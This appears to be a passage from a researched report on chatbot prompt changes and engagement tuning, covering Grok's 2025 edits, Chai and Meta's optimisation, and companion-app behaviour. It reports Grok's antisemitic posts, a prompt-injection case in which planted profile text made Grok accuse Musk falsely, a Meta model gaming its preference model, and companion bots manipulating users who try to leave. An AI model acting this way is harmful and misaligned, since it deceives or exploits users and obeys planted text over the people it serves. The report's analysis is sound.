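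### How much visible prompts helped

xAI let users extract Grok's prompts before it published any. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a February post in which Babuschkin explained that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see "what it is we're asking Grok to do". The Decoder objected that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. The chat prompt published in May supports that explanation, since it tells Grok not to mention its instructions unless the user explicitly asks.

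In February, Grok showed its prompt on request, so users could find the exact sentence responsible, and Babuschkin confirmed it the same weekend. If xAI had blocked such requests, outsiders would have seen only a change in Grok's answers, which xAI could have attributed to chance or to different search results. In May, users again asked Grok for its prompt, but they had no published copy to check its answer against, and the exact wording remains unconfirmed. xAI still restored the old prompt within about a day. Visible prompts therefore seem to have helped more with finding the cause than with reversing the change, which is quick for any prompt once the company decides to act.

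Published prompts also show only changes to the prompt. In early March, Jones confirmed that Grok was again naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. By April 13, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped doing so and replied that the question was hard to settle, even when The Decoder rephrased it. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that the company adjusted the model another way, such as through further training, but has no direct evidence. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those other controls too.

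## Grok, July 2025: edits to its political tone

xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for seven weeks, as it promised after the "white genocide" replies, when it began rewriting the chatbot's political instructions in July 2025. Nobody at the company called these edits unauthorized. It made at least five in ten days, and in the middle of them Grok spent most of a day posting antisemitic messages on X.

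### Musk's complaint and the first edits

In June, an X user objected to Grok's statement that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier. Several studies support the statement, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference.

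xAI changed the published prompt over that holiday weekend, as PolitiFact reports. One new instruction was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. Reports date the edit to either July 6 or July 7, probably because there was more than one. eWeek mentions several updates between Sunday and Tuesday. Wyatt Walls, who had posted the censoring line in February, noticed that xAI had also removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results.

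Grok's answers soon looked more partisan. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI blamed the prompt edit. In *No Grok No*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered another possibility, that Grok was relying on the few sources its search found, so one partisan source could determine an answer. The two explanations overlap, since telling Grok to distrust the media and removing the warnings about X posts would both affect which sources it relied on.

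### Sixteen hours on X

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes when users had not asked for anything of the kind. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it was removing the posts and had started blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, and credited X's "millions of users" with helping it find faults quickly. xAI also deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims but kept the one about media bias.

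xAI apologized late on Friday, July 11. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which unexpectedly added "deprecated" instructions to the ones Grok was already receiving. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces what appears to be the company's whole thread, including the full list of added instructions. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, a little over 16 hours after the update, and said that no other Grok service had the problem.

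Engineers looked for the lines responsible by ablation, removing lines and checking what changed. They blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions, one to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and one to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". In xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

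This is plausible. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about football, but following it in a thread full of extremist posts means writing an extremist reply. But xAI has not released its ablation results, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

Some observers doubted that a prompt alone could have caused the behaviour. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism, and that even if the edit had unlocked the behaviour, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety in the model itself. Mowshowitz thought further training was the more likely cause, but he wrote before xAI disclosed the added instructions, so his judgment concerned only the milder line in the published prompt. According to reports at the time, the private version of Grok behaved normally while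 the public bot did not. This supports xAI's account, because a badly retrained model would probably have misbehaved in both places, unless the bot ran on different weights.

The company's thread described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. But on July 12 Musk wrote that he had spent "several hours" trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and blamed "garbage" in the foundation model, as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Both could be right, since an instruction to be provocative produces Nazi slogans only if the model's weights make such a reply likely. Researchers could test this by giving several companies' models the same added instructions and hostile threads.

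xAI said it normally tests the whole system before a release, including how the bot's prompt copes with the range of personas found on X. Either the code update did not go through these tests or the tests missed the fault, and the company did not say which. Afterwards it simulated the threads that had set Grok off, and added monitoring and further checks before release.

### The line missing from the published history

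On July 10, Willison guessed that the two instructions from the weekend edit had caused the problem. They were the obvious candidates because anyone could read them on GitHub. Two days later, after xAI's explanation, Willison added a correction saying that the sentence about offending politically correct people did not appear in the history of Grok's published prompts.

Part of the added text, the instruction to be "extremely skeptical" and not defer to mainstream authority, was already in the prompt for replies on X that xAI published in May. This supports the company's claim that the list was old. The more provocative sentence may be from before xAI began publishing its prompts, or from a prompt it never published.

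The gap does not prove that xAI hid anything, since xAI disclosed the sentence and faulty code can assemble a prompt that its developers did not expect. But the files on GitHub were evidently copies that employees updated by hand, not a record of what the model received. Willison called this manual process inadequate and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

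That would keep the copies current, but it might not have caught this fault. The published file could have matched the deployed file exactly while other software added text to the prompt, much as the templates published in May had a slot for text that the public could not see. A reliable check would compare the approved prompt with the complete text sent to the model, excluding users' private data. xAI could do this internally even if it published nothing.

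Partial disclosure also led users and reporters to blame the line they could read, but xAI's ablations pointed to other lines. The visible line may still have contributed, since Grok received it along with the old instructions. The published and hidden edits came within about two days of each other, so the timing of the posts can't separate their effects.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and users found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer, it searched for what Musk had written on the subject. It did not consult Musk about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

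Nothing in the system prompt called for these searches. Willison's best explanation was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and inferred from this that Musk's opinion mattered. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, the reply was longer and drew on a range of sources.

By July 13, xAI had added a comment to the prompt acknowledging that this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI and that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". On July 15 it announced a stopgap prompt edit instructing Grok to answer from its "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

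A second edit dealt with Grok's surname. The model had none, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found viral jokes about the July 8 posts and sometimes answered "MechaHitler" (Willison, 2025). xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity. xAI had deleted the instructions behind the original posts within days, but by then the posts had become search results for a new model, and rolling back a prompt can't remove them.

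xAI probably kept the permission for politically incorrect claims in at least one prompt, though reports conflict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* reports that the prompt published after the apology still had it, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found the permission in the mid-July instructions, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI had removed it. The reporters may have read different files, since the bot on X and the Grok 4 assistant had separate prompts. BusinessGhana's account is the weakest of the three, because it presents an instruction as new even though Willison had quoted it on July 10.

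### The New York Times test

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of how these edits affected Grok's political answers. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They asked Grok the questions through its API, with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, and compared the answers. The table draws on The Decoder's summary.

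| Prompt | Relevant instructions or status | Reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Published after the South Africa replies | Declined to say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| July 6 | Allows politically incorrect claims | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| July 8 | xAI withdrew the July 6 edit around this date | The number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
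| July 11 | Be more independent; don't blindly trust mainstream media | There are two genders, and the other view is "subjective fluff" |
| July 15 | Earlier prompt restored, again allowing politically incorrect claims | None quoted |
| None | Version sold to businesses | More neutral, similar to ChatGPT and Gemini |

By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. They had moved its answers to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later edits brought Grok back closer to neutral.

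These results count how many answers moved but don't measure how far. Out of 41 questions, "more than half" means at least 21 moved right, and a third means about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, 21 or more would have moved right about 15% of the time, so the count alone is fairly weak evidence of an overall shift to the right. The division by subject is more convincing, as are the quoted answers, some of which reversed completely.

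The number of repetitions also matters, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that the whole analysis covered thousands of responses but doesn't give a number per question. If 2,000 of them were spread evenly over the six rows of the table, each question would have had about eight answers per prompt, enough to detect a reversal but not a slight change of emphasis.

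This design can isolate the prompt's effect by keeping the model the same. If the reporters used one model throughout, the differences in answers between dated versions came from the prompts or from random variation. But the test does not reproduce what people saw on X. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 between the July 8 and July 11 prompts, and the live bot also received search results, other people's posts and, for 16 hours, the unpublished instructions. A change in its answers could have come from any of these.

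The version with no prompt suggests that the slant came mainly from xAI's instructions rather than the weights. However, that version may still have contained some of xAI's text. By November 2025, the company's repository included "injected prefix prompts" for models served through the API, so a model might have received instructions from xAI even when a developer supplied none.

### Whose reactions counted

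xAI has not released an A/B test of these prompts or any figures on how they affected retention. The prompts varied, and the company kept some and dropped others, but the score that decided between them seems to have been largely Musk's opinion of particular answers.

Users had some influence. The June complaint came from an X user, and Musk read the replies and decided that it deserved a fix. Many other users presumably made the opposite complaint about Grok without getting a promise from him. When another user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilization was, it answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk said this would be fixed by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own causes, as New England Public Media (2025) reported.

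Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on July 8 that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. Four days later, Musk posted that he had spent hours working on the prompt himself, which suggests he was involved in the changes.

Public anger was a separate pressure and, as in May, it worked quickly. It helped push xAI to switch off the bot and delete the permission for politically incorrect claims. But by the Times's dating, xAI restored that permission a week after the antisemitic posts. This fits the company's finding that other lines had caused the posts. It also suggests that the outcry kept the instruction out only while xAI thought it dangerous. The phrase "keep it engaging" shows a wish to please users, but someone at xAI wrote it into the prompt as a goal, and there is no sign that a live test selected it.

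The July 15 edit discouraged Grok from looking up Musk's opinions, but as the owner he could still have them written into its instructions.

Grok's training limited what the prompt edits could change. A commentator who posts as Roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that a prompt cannot give a model a right-wing slant without making it "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", and that a coherent change would need thousands of carefully chosen training examples. Grok's leftward movement on social questions fits that view, although it could also be a side effect of telling Grok to be more independent. Musk drew a similar conclusion and looked to the next foundation model for an improvement.

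### Disclosure in late 2026

In November 2025 xAI still had a good reputation for openness about prompts. In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute credited it with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products, and noted that Google DeepMind and Meta released nothing for their frontier systems. "Full text" overstated what xAI released, given what had happened in July.

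The company later became SpaceXAI, a unit of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, on October 4, 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Dent (2026) was using that name by November, in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.

The prompts are still public, but in September 2026 SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated its prompt repository on November 18, 2025. It had updated three of its other repositories on September 10, and it launched Grok 4.7 that same month, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Given how often the company edited its prompts in July 2025, it is very unlikely to have kept the same ones through ten months of new models. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab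 that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

The lapse makes research like the Times test much harder. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model no longer adjusted its position to suit liberal users, but it still did so for conservative ones. The study could not establish whether xAI intended this or it was a side effect of training. Grok 3 is no longer available for further testing. With current prompts, researchers could at least run several of them on the same model to measure how much of a political shift they explain.

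### Text planted by users

Grok posted offensive material again in August 2026, for a different reason. It falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), users had put inflammatory text in their profiles and Grok repeated it. This is prompt injection, in which someone other than the maker plants text that a model reads and treats as an instruction.

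The method was already known. In December 2024 Willison relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which let attackers target particular people. Two months later Fabian Stelzer showed that planted X posts could make Grok 3 answer a nonsense phrase with a haiku.

The explanation for the August posts came from Grok's account, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, xAI had not edited the prompt and had no earlier version to restore. Publishing the prompt would not have exposed the planted text, because it was in users' profiles. The July 2025 posts also depended partly on what users wrote, and Musk blamed them at the time on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". But xAI's instructions had told Grok to take its tone from those users.

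## Companion apps: characters tuned for longer conversations

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners, mentors or fictional characters. xAI has not published a live test of the prompts it gave Grok, but two makers of companion chatbots have described their tests in detail: Chai Research, which runs the app Chai, in 2023, and Meta in March 2026. Both selected for engagement. Chai did this mainly by putting a filter between the model and the user, and Meta mainly by retraining the model, rather than by rewriting a system prompt. Prompts matter in these apps partly because users write much of the persona text themselves.

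### Chai's scoring model

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, an openly available language model, in a version fine-tuned on novels. Training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then left the chat model's weights alone and trained a second, much smaller model to predict how users would react to a reply. Whenever a user sends a message, the chat model writes four candidate replies, the scoring model rates each one, and the app shows only the winner:

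reply shown = the r in {r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄} with the highest R(r)

This has the same form as the rule for a prompt loop, but it applies to every message instead of once per test. Also, the score R(r) is a prediction based on past users, whereas a prompt loop measures how current users respond.

The researchers trained the scoring model on 50 million partial conversations, which they labeled by what users did next rather than by hand. One scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, and another did so unless the user pressed the button for a different reply. The researchers also tried star ratings, but 84% of these were the maximum four stars. A scoring model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which was within the margin of error.

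The first scheme penalizes replies that end a conversation. "Sleep well" is a good reply to someone going to bed, but it is usually the last message, so the scheme labels it a failure. A scoring model trained on these labels will tend to score replies higher if they keep the conversation open.

The researchers first ran short tests, usually of 12 hours, to see how much each scoring model lengthened conversations. The most promising ones went into 30-day tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users. One of these tests compared three scoring models with the unfiltered chatbot:

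| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The paper's summary reports that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. The two figures come from different versions, and the version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by 16.8%.

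The version that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, while the version that barely lengthened them raised retention about twice as much. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the ranking could be partly due to chance. But it suggests that removing replies people dislike does more to bring them back than choosing replies that keep them typing. A company that used conversation length as a quick stand-in for retention could have picked the wrong version.

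Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to what the chatbot writes. Adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%. A few very long conversations distorted the average, so the researchers counted only those of up to 100 messages, which left out the heaviest use. They did not measure whether users were better or worse off.

Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, and the trend had not levelled off at 24 million replies. An app with many users can therefore select more effectively than a small one, even if both start with the same chat model.

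### From filtering to retraining

Chai's next published experiment varied which model wrote each reply. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined three fairly small models, each with its own scoring filter, and picked one at random for every reply. Each model received the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, and continued in a similar style. In 30-day tests on Chai's users, the mixture had higher engagement and retention than any of its component models or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, while using about a twentieth of the computation GPT-3.5 required.

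The researchers think the mixture combined the strengths of its components and made conversations more varied. If so, users preferred a companion whose manner shifted slightly between replies, a trait nobody had written into a persona. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less informative than it looks, because Chai had tuned its own models for this kind of conversation, while OpenAI had not tuned GPT-3.5 for it.

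Chai has since moved towards retraining. Chai Research's *Strategic Round II*, a company timeline, reports that it upgraded the mixture to larger models in October 2024 and had over a million daily users by January 2025. In March 2025 it adopted a new reinforcement learning method, which it credits with a 15% improvement in engagement. The timeline gives no test design for this figure. The change fits the 2023 paper, which described filtering as a first step and set out a plan to use the scoring model to train the chat model.

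Chai also told the technology podcast Latent Space that 30-day retention tests were "insanely slow" and that it had cut its feedback loop from 30 days to about three hours. A three-hour test can't measure whether users return a month later, so it must rely on a proxy. The 2023 results are a reason for caution, since the fastest proxy in that paper ranked the versions differently from retention.

### Meta's fifteen versions

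Meta lets users create and share AI characters through AI Studio, and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind these characters, producing 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

Each round began with conversations from the version then in use. Paid annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair, and Meta trained a preference model to predict their choices. It then fine-tuned the chat model on high-scoring replies and applied reinforcement learning, with the preference model supplying most of the reward. Finally, a seven-day A/B test compared the new version with the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm.

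The tests measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is how regularly users in a group were active during the week, and depth is how active users were, counting only those who were active at all. The last two columns of the table show how often the preference model favored the new version's replies over the old one's.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on users' conversations | Preferred on internal conversations |
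|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

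Six of the eight versions improved on both breadth and depth. Version 8 fell slightly on breadth, and version 12 fell on depth. Nie and colleagues count seven, which doesn't match their own figures. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had statistically significant gains on both measures. The largest gains, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, came from different versions. Even so, four clear successes in eight attempts are strong evidence that the process raised engagement.

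Some of the gain came from images. Version 9 let users ask a character for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 let the model add images without a user request, and Meta attributes much of that version's further rise to this change.

Version 12 shows how training on a predicted reaction can go wrong. The preference model favored its replies 71% of the time on users' conversations, more than for any other version, yet real engagement did not improve. Reinforcement learning had produced replies that scored well with the preference model but did not please people. Meta concluded that a very high score was a warning sign and set a limit of 65%. It reports that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 scored 68% and had the largest rise in breadth. Disagreement between the scores on users' conversations and internal conversations seems a better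 warning. Version 12's score on internal conversations fell to 44%, while version 14's was 57%.

The live test revealed the fault because engagement did not rise. Flattery that users liked would have passed the test, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025.

Meta also measured things other than engagement, and several improved. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and lecturing and needless refusals became less common. Version 7 solved fewer problems on a hard mathematics test than the general model Meta had started from (50.5% against 68.0%), though this probably matters little to people chatting with fictional characters. The published measures do not include loneliness, dependence or any other effect on users' lives.

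### Which reactions Meta could use

Meta tested five signals from users' behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept two, continuation and the thumbs-up, and used them only as extra scores for choosing training examples. Nie and colleagues judged all such signals unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

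Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one; they wait for the answer before rating. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favors long answers over questions.

Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments, so the prediction model learns to associate approval with flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy of ChatGPT's April 2025 update, in which OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs data. Chai's continuation label has nearly the opposite fault. It counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, so it would lower a chatbot's score for the same polite goodbye that the thumbs-up signal would reward.

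The third problem is that the proportions of positive and negative reactions depend on what the user is doing. They differ between romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict the reaction fairly well from the activity alone, without evaluating the reply. Lastly, a user who is already happy or annoyed may react to the whole conversation, but the reaction is attributed to the latest reply.

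Annotators' choices were cleaner because Meta could control which pairs they compared and filter out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. But annotators weren't the app's users, and they rated how engaging a reply seemed, usually in someone else's conversation, so Meta still needed the live test.

Retraining on live conversations can pass on a habit even if it isn't rewarded and users never cared for it. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the preference model scored them, so emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model imitated earlier turns in its training conversations, many of which an earlier version had written.

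### Characters that users write

In most companion apps, users create characters that run on the company's model. Irvine and colleagues distinguish between a chatbot, which is the model, and a character, which is the same model prompted to respond as someone in particular. In Meta's AI Studio, the model receives the company's system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation, in that order, as one text. A user's description of a jealous vampire therefore influences the model in much the same way as the company's system prompt, although it comes second.

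There are far more of these personas than any company could write or test itself. Character.AI advertises millions of user-created characters, and its competitor PolyBuzz over 20 million. Writing one takes little effort, and some companies have reduced it further. In a press release, CHAI claims that offering users AI help with writing led them to create 33% more characters, with prompts of 56% higher quality. CHAI does not explain how it measured quality.

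People then choose which characters to talk to, and the apps display popular ones where new users will find them. This amounts to selection on persona text, and it doesn't require employees to write or compare personas. The personas vary because many people write them, users' choices determine which become popular, and the popular ones stay on display for others to use and imitate.

Suppose an app gives each character a share of next week's new conversations in proportion to the messages it received this week. Two characters start with equal shares, but one averages 20 messages per conversation and the other 25. The ratio of the second character's conversations to the first's grows by a factor of 1.25 every week, so after ten weeks the second gets about nine times as many (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). If its conversations are longer because it complains when people leave, the allocation rule has selected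 for complaining.

Real rankings may work quite differently. Nie and colleagues describe the design and methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque, and a ranking's effect depends heavily on what it counts. Popularity is also weaker evidence of quality than an A/B test, because users are not randomly assigned to characters and a character that becomes popular early, perhaps by imitating a famous one, gets more exposure, which makes it more popular still.

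Popular personas can also affect the weights. Meta trains on conversations with user-written characters, so popular characters supply more examples. It caps each character at 3% of the conversations it selects, but this doesn't limit a trait shared by hundreds of characters. When Meta tried selecting training prompts with low average scores, expecting them to be the difficult ones, it got four times too many from role-play and romance, so it changed the method. OpenAI had a similar problem when its Nerdy preset's frequent references to goblins spread to models without the preset.

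CHAI has also let some users train models. It claims these models had almost twice the engagement rate of its own models. Enthusiasts may understand the audience better than employees do, or the company may simply be quoting the best of many attempts, an example of the winner's curse.

Companies do screen what users write. Meta runs automatic safety checks when someone creates or changes a character, rejects any that fail and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. These checks resemble the gates on Ash's prompts, but they apply to each character separately, so they are less suited to detecting that popular characters as a group are gradually becoming more possessive.

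### What happens when users say goodbye

Companies that earn money from the use of their companion apps have a reason to keep people talking when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% of users said goodbye before leaving, and in the longest conversations on some apps, more than half did.

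The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two people independently classified the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
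| Flourish | 0% |

The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The others were claiming emotional harm, pressing the user with questions, hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physically holding the user back. The classification is fairly broad, since "You're leaving already?" counts as manipulation, though many people would say it to a friend without meaning to manipulate them.

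To test whether these replies work, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
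| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The study's best-known figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, comes from the last row. The average number of messages rose by 3.37, more than 14 times the control group's 0.23. Time in the chat rose by 82 seconds, only about five times the control figure. All five tactics had a clear effect, but the multiples are large partly because people who receive a polite goodbye hardly ever write again. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test ignoring the goodbye.

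Much of the extra engagement was participants trying again to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them participants repeated that they were going, many of them politely. Participants stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and its more forceful replies made some people angry enough to answer back. A metric that counts messages would score an annoyed reply as highly as a delighted one.

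In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Its effect does not seem to depend on attachment, though neither session was long enough for a real attachment to form.

A live test might keep or drop such replies, depending on what it measures. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. A neutral goodbye scored 46. A reply in which the character grabbed the user's arm scored 74, and one in which it claimed to exist solely for the user scored 70, so a test of long-term retention might well eliminate both. The hint scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, even though it had kept people in the conversation longest. Selection for engagement would therefore favor the tactic that users object to least. In March 2026, OpenAI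 reduced a mild version of the hint in ChatGPT, the teasers at the end of replies.

These ratings came from people imagining an app they had never used, so real users might behave differently. People may learn to resist the curiosity hook. Those who think it is meant to manipulate them respond less to it, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research.

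### Did prompts cause the manipulative replies?

De Freitas and colleagues list developers' prompts as one possible cause of the manipulative replies, along with optimization of the model and side effects of fine-tuning, but their study does not show that prompts caused them. They also leave open whether the designers know how common these replies are. The experiments establish only how the replies affect people, because the researchers took them from the audited apps and scripted them into test conversations.

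User-written personas are another possible explanation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters from the screen. If a user had written one of these as a possessive lover, the character would cling to people without any instruction from the company. This can't be the whole explanation, because Replika offers a single companion instead of a catalogue of characters, and 31% of its replies were manipulative too.

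Chai's result fits poorly with the theory that selection for engagement produces clinging. Chai had published its method for choosing replies that keep people talking, and its labels counted the final reply in every conversation as a failure. Yet of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai had the lowest rate. With 200 replies per app, the difference between Chai and Character.AI is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps Chai's later methods removed the bias, or its users disliked clinging replies and asked for different ones. The researchers also accessed Chai through an automated interface, which may have given different replies from those ordinary users got.

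Fiction in the training data could also have contributed. Characters in romances plead with each other not to go, and a model that continues text in that style may do the same with no commercial motive involved. Companies could separate these causes by running the same persona on several models, with and without an added line telling the character to accept a goodbye. The test would cost little, and if the added line worked, companies could deploy it the same day.

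### Replika, February 2023

Users who have grown attached to a persona can also lose it overnight. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), Replika gave users no notice, and about half of them had designated their companion as a romantic partner.

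*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts per day rose from 93 to 374, and the share that were negative rose from about a quarter to more than a third. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Users described their companions as "lobotomized" and themselves as rejected, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

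Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. *Alignment Is Not Enough* treats this fivefold rise as causal evidence, but the "before" figure comes from only four posts, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation. People in distress were also more likely to post. Still, the researchers found no similar rise in negative posts at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update. They also read 100 of the posts that software had classified as sad, and 60 of those linked the sadness to changes in the companion.

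It is not clear how Replika made the change. The researchers mention that the company may have adjusted its filters several times afterwards, and a stock phrase that cuts off a topic seems more likely to come from a filter than from retraining. The method made little difference to users. Some people who had never paid for erotic role-play also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

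On March 24, seven weeks after the removal, Replika let users return to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February 1. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In both cases, the company brought back an old persona for some users because people attached to it complained.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that a rollback only partly relieves users' grief over a changed companion. The researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. The average was 51 among those who imagined that the companion had turned cold, and 39 when the company also offered to bring back the old version. It was 8 among those who imagined no change and no such offer.

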